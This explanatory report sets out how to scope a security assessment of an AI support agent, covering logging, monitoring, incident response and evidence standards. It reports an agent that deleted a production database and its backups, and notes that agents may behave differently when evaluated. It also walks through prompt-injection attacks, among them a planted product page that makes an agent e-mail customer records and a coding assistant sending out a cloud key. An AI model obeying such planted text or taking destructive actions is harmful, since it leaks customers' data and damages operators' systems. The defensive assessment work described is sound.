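# Scoping a security assessment of an AI deployment: what to verify about logging, monitoring and incident response

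## AI deployments, security assessments and the records they depend on

An AI deployment is an AI model in working use, together with its standing instructions, the data it can read, the tools it can operate, the filters on its input and output, the computers that host it and the people who use it. A security assessment examines how well the deployment meets its security objectives, which in practice means how well it resists attack and misuse, and how its owner would cope if that resistance failed. Before the work starts, the assessors and the organisation agree on a scope document, which sets out what the assessment covers, the requirements it assesses against, how it will be done and what access the assessors will have. Much of this document concerns records, because assessors usually arrive after the events that interest them, and the only evidence of most of what a deployment did is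 what software recorded at the time.

Most AI deployments involve two organisations. The model provider supplies the model, often over a network interface, in which case the model runs on the provider's machines. The deployer puts the AI system to use and is responsible for it. A bank that adds a chat assistant to its app is a deployer, even if nobody at the bank has trained a model.

Many deployments now contain an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions through tools as well as producing text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as a loop. Software shows the model a list of tool definitions, and the model produces a structured request, known as a tool call. The surrounding software executes the request and returns the result to the model's input, where it can affect the next step. The model never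 accesses a database directly, because an ordinary program carries out its requests. Lookups count as tool calls just as payments do, because both reach beyond the model.

### An example system

The rest of this report uses an invented retailer as its example. The retailer runs a customer-support agent on a hosted model. The agent reads customer records, searches a document store (return policies, product pages, delivery rules), sends e-mail, and issues refunds of up to $100 without human approval. It makes 20,000 tool calls a day. Reviewing a day's calls at thirty seconds each would take about 167 hours, which is full-time work for twenty-one people. The $100 limit applies to each refund separately, so 200 refunds at the limit, one per cent of the day's calls, would total $20,000.

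The design is plausible. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries, contains a similar scenario in which an agent triages support tickets and an attacker who takes over a third-party scheduling component reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. The same agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent that reads customer records and pays out money barely fits that advice, if it fits at all.

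The retailer's system has seven parts. The last column of the table gives the usual arrangement for a company that rents its model. A company that hosts its own model runs nearly everything itself.

| Part | What it does for the retailer | Who usually runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Turns incoming text into replies and tool calls | Model provider |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions, such as the refund rules | Deployer writes it; provider's machines process it |
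| Document store | Supplies passages that go into the model's input | Deployer, often on rented cloud servers |
| Tools | Look up customers, pay refunds, send e-mail | Deployer, with outside companies for services such as e-mail |
| Filters | Block or flag suspicious input and output | Provider and deployer, each with its own |
| Orchestration software | Passes text between user, model and tools, and executes tool calls | Deployer, or a vendor that sells the agent as a finished product |
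| Log store | Keeps the records that the other parts write | Deployer for its own systems; provider and vendors keep theirs |

Nobody in that last column holds the whole record. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It reports that developers, hosts and providers each have only partial information, and that practitioners struggle with logs scattered across distributed infrastructure. The split is starkest when a vendor hosts the entire agent. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga points out that the vendor then holds the agent's step-by-step record, while the customer holds the logs of the identity service, the cloud platform and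 the business applications. So assessors need to find out early which records they can get. The system boundary, which separates the components they examine from those they rely on without examining, often falls between the deployer and its model provider.

### How a security assessment differs from other reviews

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) defines an assessment as determining how effectively something (a network, a procedure, even a person) meets specific security objectives. Assessors use three methods: testing, examination and interviewing. They give much of their attention to controls, which are measures meant to prevent, detect or limit security problems, such as the retailer's $100 refund limit. An assessor can test that limit by requesting a $101 refund and checking whether the refund service refuses it.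 She can also examine the service's configuration and ask the support manager who is told about refusals.

NIST's glossary entry for *security assessment* sets a fairly demanding standard for a control, which must be implemented correctly, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome. The limit could be configured correctly and stop every $101 request, and the retailer could still lose thousands to people who repeatedly ask for $100. It could also work on the day of the test after being switched off for most of the spring. Whether a control worked throughout a period is its operating effectiveness, which a single test cannot establish. When assessors conclude, with evidence, that the deployment fails a requirement, they report that conclusion as a finding.

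A penetration test is narrower than a security assessment, and Scarfone and colleagues treat it as one technique an assessment may use. Testers imitate real attackers and look for ways around a system's security features, often by combining several small weaknesses. They might spend a week trying to persuade the retailer's agent with false order numbers, forged staff notes and instructions hidden in product pages. The test can also show whether the defenders notice and react. But it is labour-intensive and can damage live systems, and Scarfone and colleagues suggest that once a year may be enough. A tester who persuades the agent to hand over $100 has proved one weakness but has not established whether the retailer could reconstruct a theft from four months ago.

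A compliance audit compares an organisation's practice with a written set of requirements from a law, a standard or a contract. Audits and assessments overlap, since Scarfone and colleagues count verifying compliance among the purposes of an assessment. But an auditor, unlike an assessor, may stop after checking the written requirements. If the standard requires logs of administrator log-ins but not of tool calls, the retailer can pass its audit without any record of why the agent paid a refund.

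Capability evaluations test the model alone, measuring, for example, how often it completes a programming task or complies with a harmful request. They are now common before release. Rao and colleagues consider them valuable but limited, because most are run in controlled settings that cannot reproduce the variety of real use. The six agencies add that agents may change their behaviour while being evaluated. However good the provider's results are, they don't cover the retailer's refund service or the supplier pages in its document store. Most of the retailer's risk would disappear if the same model powered a page of frequently asked questions and had no tools.

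### One event, from log to response

Suppose the retailer's document store imports suppliers' product pages every night. One page, for a kettle, contains a hidden instruction to e-mail a customer's record to a certain address whenever that customer asks about the kettle. At 14:02 a customer writes to ask why her kettle won't switch off. The agent looks up her record, searches the store, retrieves the page, answers her question and e-mails her record to that address.

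Logging means recording events in a log, which stores each event with its time and origin. Here the log gains an entry for the question, the lookup, the retrieval, the reply and the e-mail. If every entry carries the same task number, together they form a trace, the linked records of one task from the request to its last effect. At this point the entries are stored on a disk, and nobody at the retailer has read them.

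Monitoring means examining logs or live activity, by people or software, to notice problems. (Rao and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any measurement of a system in operation.) The retailer has a rule that compares the recipient of each e-mail with the address on the customer's file, and at 14:05 it finds a mismatch. The rule runs in the retailer's SIEM (security information and event management) software, which gathers logs from many systems and raises alerts. An alert is a notice that monitoring has found something suspicious, in this case a message to the analyst on duty.

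From then on she is doing incident response, which covers confirming, containing, investigating, repairing and reporting. She opens the trace and confirms that a customer's record has left the company. Next she contains the incident, which means stopping it from spreading. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises matching containment to the type of incident. If planted text has manipulated the model, responders block the source and keep the system from retrieving it again. If an agent is misusing tools, they disable the tools or make them read-only, and revoke credentials. The analyst removes the kettle page and switches off the e-mail tool, but leaves refunds running. Both steps are reversible, as the centre advises. Then she searches the logs for every other conversation that retrieved the page since the nightly copy and finds thirty-one. The customers in those conversations need a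 letter, and the engineers need to add a check on recipients before any e-mail goes out.

Logging, monitoring and incident response can each fail while the others work, so assessors have to check them separately. If the log omits retrieved pages, the analyst finds a strange e-mail but not its cause, and the next kettle owner triggers another one. If the log is complete but no rule checks it, records can leak for months. The same can happen if a good rule sends its alerts to the mailbox of someone who left in June. An analyst who gets the alert within a minute still can't stop the e-mails without a way to switch off the e-mail tool.

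An incident does not need an attacker. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* recounts how an agent at PocketOS, a software company for automotive businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task in May 2026 and deleted the production database along with its backups. The chief executive blamed a blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. NIST's current general guidance on response comes from Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*. The institute now plans to adapt it to AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, and is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents and another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. (Recent US federal documents on the subject write "SI", for super intelligence,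 where others write AI.)

### Why ordinary server logs are not enough

A conventional web server logs one line per request, recording the time, network address, page or function, status code and reply size. For the kettle incident, the retailer's servers would have logged a chat message that went through normally, a database lookup by an authorised account, a document search and one outgoing e-mail. These entries would all be accurate, but none would stand out from the day's other traffic.

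The attack, called prompt injection, consisted of plain English. It works because language models do not separate instructions from other data, according to a Center for Internet Security report summarised in Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026). An attacker can type instructions into the chat (direct injection) or plant them in a web page, e-mail or document that the system later reads (indirect injection). Neither method requires a malicious file that a virus scanner could catch. In one demonstration described by Help Net Security, a coding assistant processed instructions hidden in a documentation page and sent code and a cloud access key to an outside address. The product's default list of permitted destinations included that address, so a network rule based on the list would have let the traffic through.

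ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports a similar view among participants in a NIST workshop on AI incidents. They were concerned that the usual monitoring of networks, devices and identities may miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents. An investigator of the kettle incident needs the text of the customer's question and the retrieved page, as well as the tool call with its recipient and contents.

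Rerunning a request later is a poor substitute for having recorded it. Investigators can often reproduce a fault in conventional software by giving it the same input again. With an agent, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners explain, prompts that appear identical can lead to different actions because the model's output has a random element, the rest of the text in its input differs, or something in its environment has changed. Suppose the analyst puts the kettle question to a test copy ten times and no e-mail goes out. If the hidden paragraph triggers the e-mail one time in fifty, she will get that result about 82 per cent of the time, so it is very weak evidence that the paragraph has no effect.

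Server logs normally identify who took an action by recording an account. Surapani and colleagues observe that with agents, the user who requested the task, the actor that chose the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be distinct. The retailer's refund service will record the agent's account for every refund it pays, whether the request came from an honest customer, a fraudster or an instruction on a supplier's web page. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone with few permissions gets a trusted program with many permissions to act for them.

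The six agencies describe a case in which an attacker compromises a low-risk tool connected to a procurement agent, inherits the agent's access, then modifies contracts and approves payments. Because the attacker acts under a trusted identity, the audit logs look legitimate and detection comes late. The logs lack a link from each payment back to the person or text that initiated it, and more entries of the same kind would not help.

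Server logs are still valuable. Mitiga's co-founder, whose company sells security services, argues that an agent's account of its own actions is only a claim, and that the independent evidence is the log written by the system it acted on. This seems right, because the refund service's own log establishes that money moved, whatever the agent's trace contains. But recording everything is not a solution. The six agencies warn that long chains of reasoning and large amounts of context produce very large logs, much of which is repetitive and hard to extract useful information from. The retailer has to keep some record of 20,000 tool calls a day, many of which will contain a customer's name and address.

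## Writing the scope document

Before anyone examines the logs, the retailer and its assessors should agree in writing on which records the assessment will use and what would count as a failure. Scarfone and colleagues call this document an assessment plan and say it should answer five basic questions: what the assessment covers, who may carry it out, how the logistics work, how to handle sensitive data, and what happens if there is an incident. The plan protects the retailer from assessors accessing systems outside the agreed scope, such as the payroll database, and it protects the assessors because management has approved their work in advance.

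FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, used to require a document of this kind. FedRAMP's *Security Assessment Plan (SAP)* page lists the document's contents as scope, methodology, test plan and rules of engagement, and both the cloud company and the assessor had to sign the document. FedRAMP launched new rules in June (*Propelling Change*, 2026) and now keeps that page for reference only. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, certifications that FedRAMP runs itself no longer include a separate plan or report, although an agency that sponsors a service can still ask for both.

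FedRAMP can probably do without the plan because it has written its requirements down centrally, and assessors must check every one. It also bans "ghost rules", demands that an assessor cannot trace to a written requirement. The retailer has no central rulebook, so if its scope document doesn't mention retrieved pages, the assessors have no agreed basis for reporting a finding when the log omits them.

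### Purpose, inventory and boundary

The document should begin with the decision the report will inform and who will make it. Suppose the retailer's board will decide in December whether to raise the agent's refund limit from $100 to $250. It wants to know whether staff would notice a run of bad refunds, could stop it, and could work out afterwards what had happened. These questions are much narrower than whether the agent is secure, and they give the assessors a reason to spend their first week on refund records. The engineers who have to repair the log store will need more detail than the board, and Scarfone and colleagues suggest separate report formats when audiences differ this much.

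The next part of the document is an inventory of components and data flows. The seven parts of the retailer's system are a start, but assessors also need the model's version, the owner of each tool, the credential it uses and where it writes its log. The data flows matter as much as the components. For example, a supplier's page goes through the nightly import into the document store, then to the model provider's machines, and comes back as part of a reply or a tool call. Staff rarely remember every connection, so it helps to compare their list with the company's software invoices and its record of outgoing network traffic.

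Once the inventory is complete, the retailer and the assessors can draw the system boundary. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) includes a component if it is likely to handle federal customer data or affect that data's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The retailer can use the same test for its own customers' data and its money. This puts the nightly import inside the boundary, though nobody in customer support thinks of it as part of the agent. FedRAMP also applies the test to metadata, such as who wrote to whom and when, so the log store is inside even if the retailer strips out the text of every message.

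FedRAMP no longer uses the term "authorization boundary". Its *RFC-0005 Minimum Assessment Scope Standard* argued that the term caused confusion, because an agency's own boundary always includes resources beyond the cloud service it has bought. Companies that rent a model can likewise confuse the provider's boundary with their own. The provider may hold an excellent certificate for its hosting service, but that certificate covers only the provider's machines, not the retailer's system prompt, document store or refund service.

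The company that runs a component is not necessarily responsible for every task connected with it. The provider protects the machines that run the model and keeps its own record of requests. The retailer chooses what data to send, sets the agent's permissions, records what it sent and received, and decides when to cut the connection. Some tasks require both companies to act. If someone steals the retailer's access key, the retailer has to revoke it and the provider's systems have to stop accepting it. The scope document should name an owner for each part of a shared task, since each company can easily assume that the other is handling it.

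### Threats and requirements

A useful threat entry names an attacker or a fault, a way in, and a harm. The retailer might list customers who repeatedly claim refunds, hidden instructions in supplier pages, a thief who has the agent's credential, an employee who edits the log to cover a theft, and an agent that refunds the wrong orders with no attacker involved. Each threat calls for different evidence; the dishonest employee, for example, is the reason to check who can delete log entries. The list omits theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) because the retailer doesn't hold them. Putting the list in writing lets board members object before the work starts if they think it omits something important.

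The requirements can come from a published catalogue, such as the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix or OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*. Volunteers at OWASP, a non-profit known for its work on web security, wrote AISVS. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, covering training data, input validation, access control, agents, monitoring and logging, among other topics. AISVS is deliberately not a governance framework or a risk assessment method, so the retailer still has to work out its own threats.

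Each requirement carries one of three levels. Level 1 is a baseline for every AI application, including internal tools. Level 2 is for production systems, customer-facing systems and systems that process personal data. Level 3 is for critical infrastructure, safety-critical AI, regulated industries and high-value targets. OWASP thinks most production systems should aim for at least Level 2, and the retailer's agent meets all three criteria for it. Beard, whose employer LRQA sells AI security testing, also makes Level 2 the default in *OWASP AISVS 1.0* and reserves Level 3 for systems where business impact, regulation or pressure from attackers justifies it. A retailer whose agent could refund $10,000 at a time would have good reason to apply Level 3 to the refund tool.

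The instruction "Assess against AISVS" is still too vague. At half a day per requirement, checking all 191 would take one assessor about nineteen working weeks, and many would not apply. The chapter on training data mostly concerns the model provider. The chapter on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, matters only if the retailer uses it. The scope document should list the requirements the assessors will check and give a reason for omitting each of the others.

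The scope document should also cite requirements by version. In the reference v1.0-C9.4.3, the first part is the version of the standard, and the rest means chapter 9 (orchestration and agents), section 4 (agent identity), requirement 3. OWASP warns that identifiers may change between versions and that a reference without a version means the latest text. For example, monitoring and logging is chapter 12 in version 1.0, but it was chapter 13 in an earlier draft that survives in a partly Japanese translation, OWASP's *C13 監視、ログ記録、異常検出 (Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection)*. A contract that copied "C13.1.1" from the draft would now refer to a chapter that doesn't exist in version 1.0.

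The full text of v1.0-C9.4.3 is "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." OWASP's *Preface*, the draft's introduction, says that testing, inspection or audit should be able to objectively confirm each requirement. This one nearly meets that aim, but it sets no maximum interval, so a retailer that replaces its agent's credential every ten years would satisfy it. The scope document has to set the interval, such as ninety days.

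### Methods, dates and access

Assessors can examine, interview or test, and Scarfone and colleagues advise setting the objectives before choosing among techniques. In one of their examples, which suits the retailer well, assessors attack the system from outside and then check how much of the attack its audit logs captured. This single exercise provides evidence about both the defences and the logs.

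The document should also specify what the assessors will sample. At 20,000 tool calls a day, the retailer's agent makes about 3.7 million in six months. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) allows representative samples if the company documents and explains them. The explanation matters because a sample taken from the log cannot reveal events that were never logged. Assessors should instead sample payments from the refund service's own ledger and look for each one in the log. If they pick 300 at random and find them all, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one per cent are missing. However, a script could check every payment, and FedRAMP's guidance favours complete automated checks where they answer the question. Sampling is better used for judgements that need a person, such as whether the recorded text explains why the agent paid.

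The scope document should state both the days of testing and the period of normal operation that the records must cover. That period should start before anyone at the retailer knew about the assessment. Scarfone and colleagues observe that administrators sometimes tighten settings for an assessment and change them back afterwards. Records from April to September are harder to alter than settings in November. If the retailer deletes its logs after thirty days, the assessors will find this out while drafting the scope and will already have a problem to report.

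Each assessor needs her own account, which the retailer can watch during the work and disable at the end. Scarfone and colleagues say administrator accounts should not be shared for any reason. The retailer also creates test customers with invented orders, so that nobody tests on a real customer's record. Testing on a separate copy of the system would be safer, but copies usually differ from the original in ways that hide weaknesses, and a copy of the agent may not send its alerts to anyone. It therefore makes sense to run the more dangerous tests on the copy and the monitoring tests on the live system.

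The rules of engagement authorise conduct that company policy would normally forbid, such as planting a false product page. They should list forbidden actions just as precisely. A planted page should describe a product that no real customer will ask about, test e-mails should go only to addresses the assessors control, and test refunds should stop at an agreed total. Scarfone and colleagues recommend recording the network addresses the assessors use, so that administrators can distinguish a test from a real attack. They add that security staff can set monitoring to ignore those addresses if this suits the test's goals. Ignoring them here would defeat the purpose, because the assessors are testing the monitoring. It is better to give two senior people the schedule so that they can step in before anyone reports a staged leak to a regulator.

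A real intrusion might occur during the assessment, so the scope document should state what counts as an incident, who decides whether testing stops, and who may restart it. Scarfone and colleagues suggest that assessors leave the affected systems alone while the organisation responds. The assessors will also have copies of logs that contain customers' names, so the document should say where to store them and when to destroy them.

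### Exclusions and re-assessment

The scope document should give a reason for every exclusion. "The e-mail company has not consented to an attack on its servers" is a good reason, because testers have no right to attack them without consent. "The provider handles that" is a poor one unless the document also names the evidence that the provider does. Cost is a legitimate reason if the document states it openly. The document should also record what each exclusion leaves unknown, so that the board doesn't assume an unexamined component passed. FedRAMP similarly lets companies add material about products outside the assessed service, but they must mark it clearly and keep it separate.

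A scope document also goes out of date. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts changes by how much they affect an earlier assessment. Routine changes, such as ordinary patches, need no notice. The company must inform its customers of an "adaptive" change within ten business days of finishing it, and must announce a "transformative" change at least thirty business days before starting it. Moving to a different certification class requires a new assessment. Adding a model to an approved AI service is adaptive if no customer data reaches a new service. Adding an AI capability that affects customer data in a new way, for example by training on it, is transformative.

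These examples mostly concern what happens to the data. That is sensible for cloud services but leaves a gap for agents, because a new model can receive the same data and tools as the old one and still react differently to the kettle page. FedRAMP does expect companies to check existing functions after an adaptive change, but the retailer should go further and repeat every test whose result depends on the model's behaviour. It should also re-assess when it adds a tool, raises the refund limit or moves its log store.

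The passage of time is reason enough to repeat an assessment. On FedRAMP's older certification path, assessors may spread the full set of controls over three years, though FedRAMP prefers that they cover all of them each time. They must check eight logging controls and incident handling every year, even for Class B services, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) identifies as the former "Low" category. For Class C services, they must also check each year how the company tests its incident response. They recheck any failed control in the next assessment. The retailer could reasonably do the same, having its logging and response lines checked every year and some of the others in rotation.

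### From "review logging" to a line that can fail

Many scope documents contain a line such as "review logging". An assessor could satisfy that line by glancing at a few entries in the log store or by spending a month on it. The retailer can't fail either review, because the line doesn't define a failure.

It helps if a line in the scope document names the component, here the refund tool, and the event, here a refund request that the tool refuses because it exceeds the limit. The line also needs to state the expected record, which is an entry with the time, task number, customer account, amount and outcome. The test is a request for a $101 refund, and the retailer passes if a correct entry is in the log store within five minutes.

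One gap remains. If the assessor asks for $101 in the chat, the model may decline politely without making a tool call. The refund service then has nothing to refuse or record, and an empty log proves nothing about its logging. The request has to go straight to the refund service. The finished line reads:

> The tester sends the refund service a request for $101, using a test credential with the agent's permissions. Within five minutes, the log store must contain an entry for the refusal with the correct time, task number, customer account, amount and outcome.

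The retailer may argue for a limit of ten minutes instead of five, provided it does so before the test. Precise criteria also carry a risk, because engineers who know the assessors will test with $101 may make sure that amount works. The assessors can agree on the kind of test in advance without disclosing the amount or the time.

### The retailer's scope document

A short version for the retailer could look like this. The dates, limits and deadlines are invented.

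| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose and reader | The board will decide in December 2026 whether to raise the refund limit to $250. It needs to know whether staff can detect, stop and reconstruct misuse of the agent. |
| Components and flows | System prompt, orchestration software, document store and nightly import, customer-lookup, refund and e-mail tools, the retailer's filters, log store and SIEM. Customer messages and retrieved passages travel to the model provider. Outgoing e-mail travels to a delivery company. |
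| Boundary | All of these components are inside. Assessors rely on the hosted model and the delivery company but test the retailer's connection to each. |
| Threats | Repeated refund claims, planted instructions, a stolen agent credential, an employee who edits logs, malfunction without an attacker. |
| Requirements | Listed Level 2 requirements from AISVS v1.0, chapters 2, 5, 8, 9 and 12, and the six lines in the next table. |
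| Methods | Examine configurations and records, interview the support manager and duty analysts, test the live system with invented customers. |
| Dates | Records from 1 April to 30 September 2026. Tests from 2 to 20 November. |
| Access and rules | One account per assessor, with read-only access to logs. Test refunds stop at $1,000 in total. The head of security and the company lawyer know the schedule, and either can halt the work. |
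| Exclusions | The provider's machines and the delivery company's servers (no consent to attack them; the retailer supplies their assurance reports). Warehouse systems (no connection to the agent). |
| Re-assessment | A new model version, tool or log store, a refund limit above $250, a serious incident, or twelve months. |

The next table lists the scope items for logging, monitoring and response. Like the $101 request, the monitoring tests call the tools directly. If they went through the model and it happened to resist the attack, the alert would not be tested.

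| Line | Test | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Logging 1: refunds paid | Compare every refund in the refund service's ledger for the six months with the log store. | Every refund has a log entry with the same customer, amount and task number. |
| Logging 2: refunds refused | Send the refund service a request above the limit. | A complete and correct entry appears within five minutes. |
| Monitoring 1: repeated claims | Submit four refunds of $90 for one test customer in a day. | The analyst on duty receives an alert within fifteen minutes of the fourth. |
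| Monitoring 2: leaking records | Send a test customer's record through the e-mail tool to an address not on her file. | The analyst receives an alert within ten minutes, with a link to the trace. |
| Response 1: containment | Ask the analyst, without warning her beforehand, to stop the agent's e-mail during an agreed quiet hour. | No e-mail leaves the agent after fifteen minutes, and refunds still work. |
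| Response 2: reconstruction | Plant a page, retrieve it in several test conversations, then give the analyst the page. | Within four hours she lists every conversation that retrieved it, and her list matches the assessors' notes. |

The test lead and a senior manager of the retailer sign the document. Neither the assessors nor their firm should have built the agent or expect to be paid for repairing it, because Scarfone and colleagues warn against making one person responsible for both assessing a system and fixing the problems found.

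### Hard cases at the boundary

The retailer cannot see the logs of its hosted model. The provider may keep a detailed record of every request and release none of it, because the same machines serve thousands of other customers. The scope can still cover the model, because everything it receives from the retailer and everything it returns passes through the orchestration software. Assessors can require a full record there, including any request number the provider returns. For outside services that could affect customer data, FedRAMP asks a company to document how it uses and configures the service, why it uses it, what reduces the possible harm, and which compensating controls (substitutes for a control it cannot apply) are in place. The retailer can document all of this without access to the provider's machines. It still won't know whether a provider employee read its customers' messages,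 and it should state this in the exclusion. Prompt injection tests also send hostile text through the provider's systems, where it may look like a real attack, so the retailer needs to check the provider's terms and get written permission if they require it.

When an outside company runs a tool, such as e-mail delivery, the scope document can exclude the inside of that company's product, but it shouldn't exclude the route from the product into the retailer's refunds. Scarfone and colleagues would usually require the company's written consent before assessors test its systems, and a small retailer may never get it. The connection belongs to the retailer, though, so assessors can still check which credential the agent uses, whether that credential also allows it to read the mailbox, what the retailer records about each message, and how quickly the retailer can cut the service off. In the six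 agencies' billing scenario, the attacker came in through this kind of third-party component.

Scarfone and colleagues advise against assessing a system during an upgrade, but the retailer may not control when its provider changes the model. Some providers let customers stay on a fixed version for a time, and if the retailer has that option, it should use it during testing. Otherwise the assessors should record the model version with every result. If the version changes on the second Tuesday, the ledger comparison and the $101 refusal remain valid because neither depends on the model. The planted-page tests do depend on it, so the assessors should repeat them on the new version. Twenty failed attacks on the old version are no evidence about the new one. The six months of records may also span several versions, which the inventory should list.

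Staff use of unapproved AI services is the hardest part to scope. A support worker who pastes a customer's complaint into a personal chatbot account has moved customer data to a service the retailer didn't choose, but the chatbot isn't part of the agent and the assessors have no right to open her account. If staff use such a service to write the return policies that go into the document store, it feeds the agent and belongs in the data flows. For other uses, the scope document probably needs only one line on whether the retailer can find connections from support computers to AI services it hasn't approved; a full survey of staff AI use is a separate job. The company lawyer should read that line first, because the check involves monitoring employees.

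### How wide to draw the boundary

On a fixed budget, a narrow scope gives assessors more time for each component. Forty days of assessors' time allows ten days for each of four components, or two days for each of twenty. Two days is enough to read a component's configuration and talk to its owner, but not to do much testing. Scarfone and colleagues accept a smaller scope as a proper response to a staff shortage, and FedRAMP wants boundaries narrow enough to avoid reviewing components that make no difference to security. Narrowly scoped assessments are also easier to get permission for and quicker to repeat.

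Attackers are a reason to draw the boundary more widely. The kettle attack came in through a supplier's page and went out by e-mail, so an assessment of "the chat agent" alone could have missed both routes. A company that draws its own boundary also has a motive to leave out its weakest component. FedRAMP, for example, lets the cloud company determine what its offering contains, within the rules. The assessors should be free to contest the boundary, and the report should record any disagreement.

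Assessors can cover a wide scope by following a few dangerous paths from end to end and ignoring most of what lies beside them. Treating every component alike would spread the work too thinly and produce a long report in which nothing was tested properly. For the retailer, the two most important paths run from any text the agent reads to a refund or an outgoing e-mail. Both cross several companies, but there are few places to check. If the budget falls to twenty days, it would be better to drop one path and tell the board than to run half the tests on each.

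## What counts as verifying a control

Once the retailer and its assessors have agreed on pass conditions, they still have to agree on what evidence would meet them. For example, one requirement is that every refund by the agent has a log entry. The head of engineering's assurance that this happens is weak evidence. She may well be right, but she would probably say the same thing if the logging had failed for part of June without her noticing.

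Verifying a control means establishing whether it meets a written requirement, using evidence the assessor has obtained or checked herself. The best evidence would have looked different if the control had failed. The table ranks five kinds of evidence on that basis, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Example for the refund log | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A statement | The head of engineering says that the agent logs every refund. | She may be mistaken, or may be remembering how it worked at launch. |
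| A policy | A written rule requires one entry per refund. | Nobody may have put the rule into practice. |
| A configuration | The refund tool's logging setting is on. | It may have been off earlier, and some refunds may bypass it. |
| A sample of records | The assessor picks refunds at random from the ledger and finds an entry for each. | A rare fault may lie outside the sample. |
| A test the assessor runs | She has the agent pay a test refund and finds the entry. | Conditions on other days may differ. |

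The order is only a rule of thumb. A test tells the assessor about one event with certainty, because she caused it and knows the exact amount and time. Six months of records cover a lot of ordinary activity that she never saw. She has little choice but to test a tool that went live last week, but she needs the records to tell a board what happened over the summer.

Official guidance often accepts weaker evidence. The Government of Canada's *Logging and Monitoring*, a set of requirements for departments that use cloud services, pairs each requirement with a validation step, such as confirming that the department has implemented its event-logging policy or set the right time zone. None of these steps requires anyone to cause an event and look for its record. The NHS's *Principle C1*, guidance for people who assess the security of health organisations in England, goes further in places. For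 instance, assessors check samples of alerts to see whether staff followed the procedure. But at the level the NHS expects for monitoring coverage, assessors can rely on enquiries and documents. They examine past incidents for adequate log detail only at the level above. Such checks take little effort, and they do catch an organisation that has no logging at all.

### Examine, interview and test

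SP 800-53A, NIST's manual for assessing controls, defines an assessor's three methods. Examining means reviewing, observing or analysing a document, mechanism or activity. Interviewing means holding discussions with individuals or groups. Testing means exercising a mechanism or activity under set conditions and comparing the actual results with the expected ones. These definitions come from Revision 4, which NIST (2022) replaced with Revision 5. The new revision keeps all three methods, according to *800-53a*, an unofficial set of notes on it. Ross and Pillitteri (2024) use the same methods in *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information*, which is for organisations outside the US government that hold its sensitive but unclassified information.

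Each method has two settings, depth and coverage. Depth is how rigorous and detailed the work is, and coverage is the number and types of items or people it includes. Each setting can be basic, focused or comprehensive.

| Level | Depth of an interview | Depth of a test | Coverage | Conclusion it supports, according to NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | General questions | No knowledge of the internals ("black box") | A representative sample | The control exists and has no obvious errors |
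| Focused | Deeper questions in specific areas as well | Some knowledge, such as the high-level design ("grey box") | A representative sample and the items that matter most | There is more reason to think it is correct and works as intended |
| Comprehensive | Probing questions where answers call for them | Detailed knowledge, including source code ("white box") | A "sufficiently large" sample and the items that matter most | There is still more reason to think so, and to think it works consistently over time |

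The two settings are independent. The retailer's assessors could study the refund tool down to its source code and take only a quick look at the customer-lookup tool. NIST doesn't specify how large a sample is sufficient, and leaves the organisation to decide in consultation with the assessors.

NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview* uses a different verb for each depth of examination. An assessor reviews a document at the basic level, studies it at the focused level and analyses it at the comprehensive level. For a mechanism, the corresponding verbs are observe, inspect and analyse. Observing means looking at the mechanism directly rather than reading someone else's description of it. By this standard, an assessor who opens the logging setting from her own account has observed it, but if the retailer e-mails her a screenshot, she has only reviewed a document.

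For each requirement, Ross and Pillitteri list things to examine, people to interview and mechanisms to test. Assessors choose from these lists, and there is no minimum number of methods. This flexibility is reasonable for a guide that thousands of different organisations may use, but a scope document that only cites the guide leaves the choice of evidence to the assessor. The retailer's scope document should name the method, depth and sample for each line.

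### One requirement, three methods

Suppose the retailer's refund logging has two faults that no manager knows about. An engineer switched it off for nine days in June because a disk was full. Also, whenever the payment company is slow to respond, the refund tool resends the request by a backup route that writes no log entry.

The assessor begins by examining the evidence that log records are generated, for which Ross and Pillitteri suggest policies, design documents, configuration settings and the records themselves, among other things. The policy requires an entry for every refund, and logging is turned on in the settings. She scrolls through a few pages of entries from August. They look complete, but they would look the same if some were missing, because a missing entry leaves no gap on the screen. She could have found the June outage in the setting's change history, if the retailer keeps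 one and she thought to ask for it. She would have found the back-up route in the design document only if somebody had updated it.

Next she interviews staff. The support manager sincerely tells her that the system has logged every refund since launch. When she asks the duty engineer what happens if the disk fills up, he remembers what happened in June. A basic interview with the support manager alone would have produced a confident but wrong answer. Nobody mentions the back-up route, because the developer who wrote it left in the spring. An interview can bring out facts that nobody wrote down, but this depends heavily on whom the assessor asks and how.

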